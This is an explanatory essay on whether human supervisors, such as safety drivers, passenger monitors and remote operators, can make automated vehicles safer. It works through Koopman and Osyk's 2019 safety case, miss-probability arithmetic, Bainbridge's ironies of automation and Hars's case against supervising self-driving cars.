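# Whether a human supervisor can ensure the safety of a vehicle that drives as well as a human or better

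## What a human supervisor of an automated vehicle is asked to do

An automated vehicle's software steers, accelerates and brakes, sensing the road through cameras and often through radar and lidar (ranging by laser). Developers usually begin with a human supervisor in charge of the vehicle, who does not drive but has to notice when the software fails and act in time to prevent a crash. While the software is poor, the supervisor is clearly useful, because the car makes a mistake every few miles and the supervisor intervenes. The supervisor's usefulness gets harder to judge as the software improves, and is hardest to judge once the car crashes no more often than human drivers do.

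In October 2026, for example, every Tesla robotaxi in California had a driver behind the wheel to intervene if needed, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Its author took a ride and saw no mistakes, but concluded very little from it, because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes and even a mediocre system can deliver a good ride.

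*Safety Drivers for Robocars* (Templeton, 2018) gives a rough figure of one police-reported accident per 500,000 miles for ordinary drivers. If an automated car has the same record, a supervisor who rides in it for 100 miles each working day will wait, on average, 5,000 working days, or about twenty years, for the first such crash to prevent. This raises the question of whether the supervisor can still make the car safer, and whether anyone could show it.

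### The task, step by step

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guide, names two broad duties: to anticipate a failure and to control the vehicle during one.

The supervisor has to watch the road as closely as a driver would, but without driving, and notice when something is wrong. Sometimes the car does something it shouldn't, such as drifting towards the kerb, but often it fails to do something it should, such as slowing for a pedestrian. The supervisor then has to judge whether the system is about to correct the problem by itself, which an ordinary driver never has to do. If it isn't, the supervisor has to choose between braking and steering (a hard stop may be the worse choice with a lorry close behind), and then brake or steer with hands and feet that may have been idle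 for an hour.

Judging whether the system will act takes up most of the supervisor's available time. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 miles an hour, about 18 metres a second, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 23 metres. A system that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, has to begin 53 metres from the pedestrian. A supervisor who sees no braking at that point has 30 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to conclude that none is coming and get a foot onto the pedal. If the system instead brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it begins 32 metres away, and the supervisor has only 9 metres, or half a second.

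A supervisor can avoid this problem by acting early, before knowing what the system would have done. Most early takeovers are unnecessary and harmless, but a few will cause a crash that the system would have avoided, for instance when the supervisor brakes suddenly and is hit by the car behind. An assessment of the supervisor's effect on safety has to count these harmful interventions as well as the crashes the supervisor prevents.

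Templeton likens the job to a driving instructor's. Many instructors have their own brake pedal, and society lets them supervise bad drivers on public roads every day. He also mentions airline pilots, who oversee automatic flight for most of a journey and do it well. Both comparisons favour supervision, but Templeton says that pilots usually have plenty of time once they take over. He also says that supervising a car is harder than teaching a learner because it goes on for so long and because a better car makes constant attention more difficult, which experiments have examined. The consortium's guide also warns that as failures become rarer, test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer stretches.

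If the system has failed and the supervisor slips at any of these steps, the crash happens. The miss probability is the probability of such a slip, given a system failure. Templeton thinks developers can and should measure it, on the road or in simulators. He leaves open whether it is one in 100 or one in 100,000, a difference that matters greatly to a safety argument.

### Four people who might be doing it

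The best-prepared supervisor is the safety driver, a trained employee or contractor who supervises a vehicle under test, usually from the driver's seat with the ordinary controls. The consortium recommends that safety drivers have at least three years' driving experience, no recent serious violations, and instruction in the particular system's weaknesses. For early testing it also recommends a second person on board. In Templeton's description of such crews, one person watches the road constantly while the other mostly monitors the software but glances up often and can shout a warning. The second person also makes the work less boring, which may matter as much as having someone else watch the road. In July 2026 the standards body SAE International added a procedure for certifying these drivers' skills, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*.

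The owner of a car with driver assistance must perform the same five steps without this preparation. Nobody selected the owner for the task or limits how long they supervise the car, and they bought the feature hoping to do less.

A passenger-seat monitor is an employee who rides beside an empty driver's seat. Tesla used them in Austin, and Understanding Robots reports that most of its Texas fleet still carried them in January 2026, when the first few cars there began to run without one. The monitor can see nearly everything a driver sees, but the steering wheel and pedals are on the other side of the car, so the monitor must rely on whatever other means the company provides for stopping it.

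The role of remote operator causes the most confusion because the term covers both people who supervise and people who do not. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) separates remote driving from remote assistance with the example of a vehicle that needs help with a passing manoeuvre. Someone who performs the manoeuvre from a distance is driving, while someone who sends instructions for the vehicle to carry out itself is assisting. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses remote assistance. Its *Fleet response* (2024) describes the car requesting context from a human agent when it encounters something unusual. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that these agents "do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026).

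An agent who only responds to a car's requests for help is not supervising it, because the car has to detect the problem first. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which is more than forty cars per agent and too many for one person to watch. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, can be driven by a remote operator when it gets stuck, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk*. But recovering a car that cannot continue is a different job from catching a failure at speed.

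Some critics reject this separation. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a car is not really in autonomous mode while it is requesting help from a human. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), after writing to seven companies, said that remote assistance raises questions about how autonomous these vehicles are. They have a point about dependence, since a remote agent's wrong answer could send a car into danger, but it does not follow that the agent would catch a failure the car never reported.

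In true remote supervision, a distant person watches a moving test vehicle and must intervene unprompted. This is possible in principle, but SAE International declined to give even preliminary guidance on it in *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), because too little was known.

### Who must watch, and who gets a warning

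SAE's levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, describe how driving is divided between the human and the system, though people often read them as a scale of quality. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for supervision. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, describes the human's part in each. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives, and you must be available to take over upon request. At Level 4, the system drives within a limited service area, and you are a passenger.

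*Level of Driving Automation*, a table of the roles at each level, makes the Level 2 driver responsible for supervising the system and intervening as necessary, and gives the system no duty to call for help. A Level 3 system must recognise when it has a relevant fault or is about to leave its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for), and issue a timely request for the human to take over. The human may look away until then. This works for every failure that the system detects, but if it misses one, such as when it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, it makes no request and quite possibly nobody is looking. At Level 4 the system must bring itself to a safe state, and the passenger has no duty at all.

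A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is designed to drive without a human, but during the test a human has to catch the failures that come without warning. In practice, the safety driver's task resembles the Level 2 owner's, though the safety driver is better trained.

The levels also describe a role, not how well anyone performs it. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who fails to monitor the road "still has the role of driver". A court or an insurer can therefore use a Level 2 label to determine whose job it was to watch the road, but not whether anyone was watching or how well the car drives.

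### What "as good as a human" means

Human-level driving means a crash rate, averaged over many miles, equal to that of human drivers on comparable roads, and superhuman driving means a lower one. *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2023) asks which human drivers to compare with, and when and where they drive. A robotaxi that stays off icy roads should not get credit for crashing less often than people who drive on them. Crash severity also matters. Templeton roughly estimates that human drivers have one minor scrape per 100,000 miles and one death per 80 million, so a system could prove superhuman at avoiding scrapes long before anyone knew whether it was superhuman at avoiding deaths.

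Even if a fair comparison shows that an automated system crashes less often than human drivers on average, it can still crash more often in unusual situations. Suppose that one million of every 100 million miles driven involve something unusual, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a fire hose across the street. Over 100 million miles, human drivers have 200 crashes, 180 in the ordinary miles and 20 in the unusual ones. The automated system has 120 crashes, with 60 in each group. It has 40 per cent fewer crashes than the humans overall, but three times as many in the unusual miles.

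These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Templeton writes that robots are more diligent than people and sense some things better, but do worse than people at others. The Straits Times reports that two US agencies opened several investigations after Waymo cars drove past school buses while pupils were getting on or off. These incidents show the kind of situation in which a person in the car might know at once what the software had missed. Human drivers also pass school buses, and the incidents don't establish that Waymo cars do it more often.

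The best reason to keep a supervisor in a superhuman car is to prevent crashes in the unusual miles. If the supervisor prevented half of those 60 crashes, the total would fall from 120 to 90. But the supervisor would have to be alert in one mile out of a hundred, without knowing beforehand which one, and leave the car alone in the other ninety-nine, where it drives better than the supervisor does.

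### Two claims, and what a safety case does with them

Companies and regulators claim that an automated vehicle and its supervisor are together safe enough, and that the supervisor contributes a known amount to that safety. They often shift between these two claims without distinguishing them.

A good record can support the first claim without supporting the second. Suppose a supervised fleet has four police-reported crashes in 10 million miles, where human drivers at Templeton's rate would have had twenty. Without supervisors, the cars might also have had four, in which case the supervisors prevented none. They might have had 400, of which the supervisors prevented 99%. Or they might have had two, of which the supervisors prevented one while causing three others. The record is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether removing the supervisors would increase crashes, reduce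 them or make no difference.

For the people who share the road with a test fleet, the first claim may be all that matters. Templeton argues that if the car and crew together crash no more often than an ordinary driver, the project endangers the public about as much as pizza delivery does. The second claim has to be addressed when the company plans a change, such as removing the supervisor, installing new software or giving one person several cars to watch. It is also needed to predict the combined crash rate instead of waiting to observe it. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) makes this prediction from the system's failures and the supervisor's misses.

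Such predictions are simplest if the software's errors and the supervisor's are independent. Templeton expects that they roughly are, and hopes that supervisors will err less often when the software struggles, since complex traffic that troubles the software may also make the supervisor more alert. But a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, for example, is hard for both a camera and a person to see, so the supervisor is more likely to miss the pedestrian when the software does.

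All this belongs in a safety case. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) uses the definition from UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Whoever writes the case starts with a top claim, such as "this vehicle is safe enough to test in this city", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. Wagner and Carlan call the argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true.

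A developer who counts a supervisor towards the vehicle's safety makes the supervisor's performance one of those premises. Say the target is one crash in 500,000 miles and the vehicle alone would crash once in 50,000. The developer can close the gap by claiming that supervisors prevent nine crashes in ten. The arithmetic is valid, but the argument is sound only if the nine-in-ten figure is right. A clean licence and a training certificate are evidence that someone drives competently, but the claim needs evidence that this person catches the failures this version of the software produces, in the sixth hour of a shift as well as the first. Wagner and Carlan want developers to re-examine a safety case after every safety-relevant change, and that should include the claim about supervisors. If an update removes the frequent, obvious failures, the old figure may be badly wrong for the rare ones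 that remain.

Once the vehicle meets the safety target without a supervisor, its developer can keep one on board as a precaution without claiming in the safety case that the supervisor makes the vehicle safer. The developer then only has to show that harmful interventions by the supervisor are too rare to use up the vehicle's margin over the target. A developer who still wants to claim that supervisors improve safety in the unusual conditions where the vehicle drives worse than a person has to show that they succeed in the situations they encounter least often.

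## Koopman and Osyk's 2019 safety case for supervised road testing

In April 2019 Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk set out what a developer would have to show to rely on a supervisor during road tests. They wrote mainly about prototypes with a safety driver, though they suggest a similar analysis could apply to highly capable driver assistance in production cars. They argue that supervisors tend to get worse as the software gets better, so a developer can't assess the supervisor without knowing how the software fails.

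### The three claims

The safety case claims that the supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time, that the supervisor then handles the failure adequately, and that the failures follow a pattern that a human can effectively supervise.

To support the claim about alertness, a developer might limit shifts, train supervisors and monitor them with a camera. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists relying on perfect human supervision among the mistakes developers make in safety arguments, because people struggle with monitoring tasks. The developer therefore has to state how much inattention the safety case can tolerate, which depends on how often the car needs the supervisor to intervene.

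An alert supervisor can still respond badly, for instance by swerving when braking would have been enough. The vehicle must also respond to the supervisor's commands. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a faulty design in which the emergency button sends its signal to the same computer that runs the driving software. If that computer fails, the button may not work, however quickly the supervisor presses it. A developer can check much of this on a closed track by making the car fail on purpose and recording what supervisors do, although people on a test track expect trouble.

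The claim about the pattern of failures was new. A year earlier, in the op-ed *A Way Forward for Safe Self-Driving Car Road Testing* (2018), Koopman had proposed a simpler strategy of making sure that the safety driver always pays attention, has time to react, and can make the vehicle respond. He wrote that "whether the autonomy fails doesn't enter into it", except that the software has to give up control when the driver takes over. A company could explain its testing in these terms without revealing anything about its proprietary software. The 2019 case is more demanding, because a company that claims its vehicles' failures are suited to human supervision has to tell reviewers what those failures are.

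Koopman and Osyk say that a car needs an "appropriate" failure profile, meaning the types of failure as well as their frequency, rather than a low failure rate, because a person can supervise some kinds of failure better than others. Suppose two prototypes would each crash once in 20,000 miles without a supervisor. One drifts slowly out of its lane, and its supervisor sees it begin to drift several times a day. The other drives flawlessly for months and then turns sharply into oncoming traffic. The same person might be an excellent supervisor of the first car and useless in the second.

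### From failures to crashes

Koopman and Osyk treat the car and its supervisor as one combined system. Leaving aside the crashes that supervisors cause by intervening needlessly, its crash rate is:

*combined crash rate = autonomy failure rate × miss probability*

Here, an autonomy failure is an event that would end in a crash if nobody intervened. If the software fails 50 times per million miles and the supervisor misses one failure in ten, the car crashes five times per million miles. This calculation holds by definition, even if the software's and supervisor's errors aren't independent.

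The formula becomes misleading when a developer changes one factor and assumes the other will stay the same. Suppose a developer finds a miss probability of 0.001 with software that fails 1,000 times per million miles. An update then cuts the failures to 50. With the old miss probability, the developer would predict 0.05 crashes per million miles. But if the supervisors have got used to a car that rarely fails, and now miss one failure in ten, the actual rate is 5 crashes per million miles, a hundred times the prediction.

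A supervisor is probably more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. Someone who expects the car to fail in the next few minutes has a good reason to keep watching, but after months without a failure, watching seems pointless. A supervisor whose mind has wandered must then work out what is happening on the road before acting. Rare failures also give supervisors less practice at taking over, so they know less about how the car behaves when they do. In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Koopman calls complacency "the expected outcome" of having a person supervise a system that usually works.

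Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, also report that attention gradually fell as people became accustomed to the technology. Seven people took turns acting as the safety driver over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. An infrared camera recorded which way their heads pointed while the car's sensors located nearby pedestrians and vehicles, and the researchers compared the two, mainly at one busy junction. They classed attention as low in 10 laps and regular in 15.

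This is only weak evidence that the miss probability rises. The classification method splits any set of laps into a more attentive and a less attentive group, so the ten low laps may not have been dangerous. Gerling Konrad and colleagues also tracked people's heads rather than their eyes, and they counted the objects people faced, which doesn't measure how many failures they would have missed. Someone who turns towards fewer parked cars on a later lap may have learned which ones matter.

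### Five regions of failure frequency

Koopman and Osyk divide the development of a driving system into five regions. In region 1, the car starts to run off the road every few seconds, and the supervisor should stop the test and demand more development. Koopman and Osyk assume that nobody would operate such a car on public roads, so they don't assess its risk.

In region 2 the car fails fairly often, but most of the time it works or does nothing harmful. The supervisor is likely to stay attentive, because the next failure is probably only seconds or minutes away. The main risks are that the supervisor responds badly or eventually gets tired.

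Koopman and Osyk call region 3 the "valley of degraded supervision" and consider it the most dangerous region, because the car fails too rarely to keep the supervisor engaged but still often enough to be a serious hazard. The supervisor may lose focus and react too late, or lose track of the surrounding traffic and react wrongly.

In region 4, the system fails very rarely and detects most of its failures itself. If it warns the driver early enough, even a fairly disengaged driver may cope well enough for the driver and system together to be acceptably safe. Koopman and Osyk compare this region to Level 3 automation.

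The warnings may matter as much as the low failure rate. Suppose that the system warns the supervisor of nine failures in ten, and that the supervisor misses 5 per cent of the failures with a warning and 90 per cent of those without. The supervisor then misses 13.5 per cent of all failures, and two-thirds of those misses are failures that the system didn't detect. A car that failed just as rarely but gave no warnings would be much harder to supervise, so a developer can't tell from the failure rate alone whether its car has left the valley.

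In region 5 the car is expected to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case it does. The supervisor's tasks are the same as in region 4, but nobody expects the supervisor to have to perform them. Koopman and Osyk say it is difficult to know how to evaluate such a supervisor's effectiveness.

They think supervisors probably become less reliable all the way from region 1 to region 5, and that the danger declines after region 3 only because failures become so rare. They therefore call relaxing supervision as the software matures an intuitive but "dangerously incorrect" approach. They say that between regions 2 and 3, a developer should do more to keep supervisors vigilant and trained, and should periodically revisit the safety argument. The problem diminishes once the car alone is nearly as safe as a human driver.

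Koopman and Osyk draw two hypothetical curves through these regions, one for a car that is relatively easy to supervise and one for a car that is harder to supervise. Under supervision, the harder car is for a while less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver, while the easier one stays safe enough. They didn't fit either curve to measurements, so they don't estimate how deep the valley is or where it begins, and they don't establish that any particular test programme has to pass through one.

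### A worked example

The failure rates and miss probabilities in the following table are invented for illustration. The target is the crash rate of a human driving alone, taken as 2 per million miles. This matches the one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles used earlier and is close to the 190 crashes per 100 million miles that Schwalb's *What Makes It Testable* (2017) gives for the United States in 2015. The last column assumes a supervisor who covers 100 miles each working day.

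| Autonomy failures per million miles | Miss probability | Combined crashes per million miles | Highest miss probability that meets the target | Average working days between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 | 0.002 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 0.04 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | no limit | 50,000 |

When software failures fall from 1,000 to 50 per million miles, the supervised car's crash rate rises fivefold, from half that of a human driver to two and a half times that rate. After this valley in safety, the crash rate falls again, although the supervisor keeps getting worse.

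Better software leads to more crashes, and so produces a valley, only if the miss probability grows by a larger factor than failures shrink. In the example, failures shrink by a factor of 20 and the miss probability grows by a factor of 100. If the miss probability had grown only tenfold, to 0.01, the car with 50 failures would have had 0.5 crashes per million miles, and the improvement would have made testing safer. So even solid evidence that supervisors pay less attention to more reliable cars wouldn't prove that the valley exists. One would also have to know how much less attention they pay and how that affects the miss probability.

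The miss probability also can't exceed 1, so a supervisor who misses one failure in ten can get at most ten times worse. If the software improves more than tenfold, crashes must fall. The valley is therefore mainly a danger for programmes whose supervisors start out very good. But a programme that puts a car with 1,000 failures per million miles on public roads needs very good supervisors, because supervisors who missed one failure in ten would let that car crash 100 times per million miles.

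A developer can also try to prevent the valley. If the car fails 50 times per million miles, supervisors who miss no more than 4 per cent of the failures would keep its crash rate at or below the human rate. A company might achieve this with careful selection, short shifts, a second person in the car and a camera that detects inattention. This is harder for a manufacturer that sells the same software to the public, because it could use only the camera. Koopman says in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to this kind of automation is making sure that the human can intervene effectively, which he calls "easier said than done".

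The example counts only failures that would cause a crash if the supervisor missed them, and one of those every ten working days wouldn't keep anybody alert. Supervisors in region 2 stay alert because the car also makes many smaller mistakes, such as braking late or wandering within its lane. An update could remove those small mistakes without fixing the dangerous ones, and the software would seem much better to the people in the car. Supervisors would then relax while the failure rate stayed at 1,000 per million miles. If their probability of missing a failure rose from 0.001 to 0.01, crashes would increase from 1 to 10 per million miles.

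### Where the argument from supervision is weakest

The risk to other road users is highest in the middle rows of the table, but the supervisor contributes least to the safety argument in the bottom row. At 50 failures per million miles, the supervisor prevents 45 crashes, but the developer needs the supervisor to prevent at least 48. The car's safety depends on whether the claims about the supervisor are true. The developer can check these claims because a fleet that drives a million miles will have about 50 failures, and the developer can count how many the supervisors caught.

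When the car has 0.2 failures per million miles, the supervisor prevents 0.08 crashes over that distance, or one every 12.5 million miles. If the supervisor missed every failure, the car would still crash only a tenth as often as a human driver. Even the car with 2 failures per million miles would meet the target if its supervisor missed them all. Testing either car is much safer than testing the car with 50 failures per million miles because the software fails less often. The developer could delete the three claims about supervision from the safety case without weakening it.

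Koopman's later method of monitoring safety cases leads to the same result. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to repair the argument. For the car with 50 failures, "supervisors miss no more than 4 per cent of failures" would be a good SPI. But the car with 0.2 failures meets the target even if supervisors miss every failure, so there is no threshold they could cross. The company can't detect that the car has become unsafe from records of its supervisors' attention, however good those records are.

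Koopman elsewhere separates the safety of road testing almost entirely from the safety of the technology. In his view, safe testing depends on whether a company can consistently provide a driver who is alert and able to react, while the safety of the technology concerns what the car can do without that driver. The separation makes sense in regions 2 and 3, where everyone expects the prototype to have defects and the driver is there to catch them. It doesn't work in region 5, because when the driver can't change whether the car meets the target, the test is safe only if the technology is.

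### Is the weakness harmless?

A supervisor is only a precaution in a car that is safe enough without one, so none of this matters if the failure rate really is that low. The failure rate in the table is stipulated, but a developer has to establish it, and doing so is one of the main purposes of road testing. Someone who defends the test by saying that the car hardly ever fails is therefore assuming the test's result. A developer can use that defence after the car has driven enough miles, but something else had to keep the public safe during those miles.

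*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates the minimum test distance for the ideal case in which the car never fails. The distance is −ln(α) divided by the highest tolerable failure rate, where α is the accepted risk of wrongly approving a car that fails more often than that. For a rate of 2 failures per million miles and an α of 5 per cent, it is about 1.5 million miles. Failures that supervisors caught also count, so driving that distance without a crash isn't enough.

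Assessing safety by deaths requires far more driving. The formula gives about 750 million kilometres, using the same paper's estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, say that ten million test miles without a substantive incident would be a hundred times too few to prove that a car is as safe as a typical human driver. They write that reaching the point where dangerous events are too rare to measure is "only a first step".

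Updates add to the difficulty. The simplest statistical models assume a constant failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that this assumes a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, and that developers typically update their vehicles during road testing. The paper also suggests that the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant through the updates if separate safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning keep it far below the failure rate of the learned software. But a developer who relies on this needs evidence that the subsystems catch the new version's failures as well as the old one's.

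Until the failure rate is established, the supervisor matters mostly if the developer has underestimated it. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that its car fails 0.2 times per million miles, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 10. Even at the higher rate, a supervisor who covers 100 miles a day would wait an average of 1,000 working days, or about four years, for a failure. The supervisor therefore can't tell from experience which rate is correct, and will probably be equally inattentive at either. If the supervisor has a 0.6 probability of missing a failure, they prevent 0.08 crashes per million miles at the lower rate and 4 at the higher rate. Weighted by the probability of each rate, about 85 per cent of the expected benefit comes from the case where the developer is wrong.

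This is a good argument for keeping the supervisor, since preventing 4 crashes in 10 would be valuable if the developer were wrong about the car. But the supervised car would then still have 6 crashes per million miles, three times the human rate, so the supervisor isn't enough to make the test safe. To meet the target, the supervisor would have to miss no more than one failure in five, perhaps after years of watching the car drive without a failure.

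A small fleet limits the harm. Over 100,000 miles, the bad car and its inattentive supervisor would have 0.6 crashes on average, compared with 0.2 for human drivers. A city might accept that for a short trial, as it accepts learner drivers. But knowingly accepting a possible extra risk is different from being told that the supervisor has removed it.

Simulation, closed-course trials and sound engineering can break the circle by providing evidence about the failure rate before the car reaches a public road. Koopman and Wagner note that aircraft makers rely on thorough testing, good engineering and safety culture rather than flying a new design for billions of hours to measure its crash rate. But they also say that simulation leaves open whether developers have included enough unusual cases, and that nobody knows how to prove that technology based on machine learning will be safe. If the software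 has an undiscovered weakness in those cases, the supervisor may be the only protection.

The developer could also shift the safety argument gradually from the supervisor to the software. It would start with a car that fails often, measure the miss probability on plenty of failures, and keep measuring as the software improves. The requirement would get easier to meet, because the highest tolerable miss probability rises from 0.002 at 1,000 failures per million miles to 0.04 at 50 and 0.2 at 10. But the developer would have fewer and fewer failures on which to test its supervisors, and it would have to keep showing that they meet the requirement until it had shown that the software alone fails no more than twice per million miles.

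## Whether a less able driver can supervise a better one

In Koopman and Osyk's safety case, supervisors get worse mainly because a reliable car makes them inattentive. An older argument applies even to attentive supervisors, who must judge whether the car is driving well although they drive worse than it does. If people can't judge a driver better than themselves, shorter shifts and better training won't make supervision effective.

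### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process industries, where operators watch over a plant that largely runs itself. She says designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the work as they can, and leave the operators with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

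Taking over requires skills that fade from disuse. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge says that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. She adds that operators have to take over when something unusual is happening and the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

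Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asks who will notice if the alarm fails.

Bainbridge's "more serious" irony is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. She calls this "an impossible task". The computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

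Bainbridge's point about skills is weaker for safety drivers than for plant operators. Safety drivers can drive by hand for part of each shift, a remedy she suggests for operators, and many of them presumably drive home afterwards. Her point is stronger for owners whose cars do nearly all their driving. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have, and later generations of drivers could lack driving skills in the same way.

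The point about judgement depends on why the company automated the job. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which restates Bainbridge's argument, acknowledges that automatic control may be cheaper than the operator without being more reliable. An operator who does the job better than the machine can reasonably overrule it, and so can the supervisor of a prototype that drives badly.

A supervisor's judgement can still be useful when the car drives better than any human, because people know what good driving looks like. A passenger can see that a car is heading for a barrier even if they couldn't plan a better path. If the car crashes less often than people mainly because it never gets tired or looks at a phone, the supervisor understands the task well enough but has to stay constantly attentive, which the car does better. For driving, then, Bainbridge's point about vigilance is a stronger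 objection to human supervision than her point about judgement.

### Hars's case against supervising cars

In *Supervising autonomous cars on autopilot*, Alexander Hars (2013) applied similar reasoning to cars while several American states and the United Nations were debating new traffic laws. Lawmakers liked the idea of a supervising driver because it settled who was responsible for a crash. Hars argued that once a car could drive itself for long periods in city, country and motorway traffic, supervising it was neither possible nor necessary. He thought a legal duty to supervise would delay a technology that could save many lives.

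He gives two reasons why supervision is impossible. People stop paying attention after many miles without incident, and even an alert driver wouldn't know which situations the car can handle. A manufacturer can describe the limits of a system that only works in motorway traffic jams. Once the car also drives in rain and on city streets, the list of limits gets too long to write down concisely, let alone memorise.

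Hars argues that supervision is unnecessary because the car constantly assesses its surroundings with its own sensors. If it can't handle some situations, it "must be able to detect such situations automatically" and ask the driver to take over.

Hars overstates the first claim. He writes that a normal person will no longer pay attention, "Period!", but a supervisor who catches four failures in ten still prevents crashes. He is also writing about average drivers, not trained employees. A supervisor can notice that the car isn't slowing for a stopped lorry without having a full list of its abilities, although knowing its weaknesses would help them decide sooner whether to brake.

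The second claim matters more. Hars is in effect describing Level 3 automation, which protects people only from the failures that the car detects. Somebody would have to watch for the other failures, which Hars has argued people cannot do. His case for dropping supervision therefore depends on how well cars detect their own limits.

### The comparison with an aircraft autopilot

People who defend supervision often mention airline pilots, as Templeton does. Hars rejects the comparison for three reasons.

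The first is that air currents and ice on the wings make an aircraft's movement hard to predict, so a trained pilot may understand it better than the software does, whereas a car's movement on a road is easy to calculate. This is true but does little to support Hars's argument, because the difficult part of driving is predicting what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will do, and a person may well be better than the software at that.

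His second reason, that split-second emergencies are very rare in flight but frequent on the road, is much better. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. Her example of a fast process is a nuclear reactor, which she contrasts with an aircraft. A car in city traffic is more like the reactor, because its supervisor may have a second or two to act.

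Hars's third reason is that pilots supervise for a living, train continually and work under rules meant to keep them alert, and no one could realistically demand the same of ordinary drivers. This is a reason not to rely on owners to supervise their cars, but it doesn't apply to a test programme that selects and trains its safety drivers and limits their hours.

A car also differs from an aircraft in flight because it can stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which rules out an aircraft in mid-air. A car can often pull over by itself when it detects a fault, so it needs a human less than an aircraft does, but only for the faults it detects.

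### Can a car detect its own limits?

Hars infers that because cars need to detect their limits, they will. Designers can sensibly require cars to do this, but the requirement isn't evidence that any car meets it.

A car can easily detect some limits, for example that it is about to leave its mapped area or that a camera has stopped sending images. Detecting that it has misinterpreted the road is much harder, for instance by classifying a lorry across the lane as an overhead sign.

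The car's measure of its own confidence doesn't solve this. Machine-learning models can make wrong decisions even at 99 per cent confidence, according to *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems*. Even if that figure is accurate, one in a hundred such decisions is wrong, and a car that asks for help only when it is less confident won't ask about any of them. Most of these errors are probably harmless because the car looks again a moment later, but those that persist can be dangerous.

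The boundary of the operational design domain is also not always clear. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) proposes that a system should notify people when it reaches this boundary, but says the boundary could be difficult to detect. It also proposes a safety margin around the expected conditions. A margin would help with fog that thickens over several minutes, but not with a strange event on a familiar street in good weather.

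Road tests give more direct evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* distinguishes passive disengagements, which the car starts after detecting a failure or danger, from active ones, in which the supervisor takes over though the car has detected no problem. Some active disengagements are unnecessary, such as when the supervisor doesn't trust the car in an unfamiliar traffic pattern or finds the ride uncomfortable, so counting them all exaggerates how often cars fail to recognize their limits. But Hars's premise holds only if every active disengagement is unnecessary.

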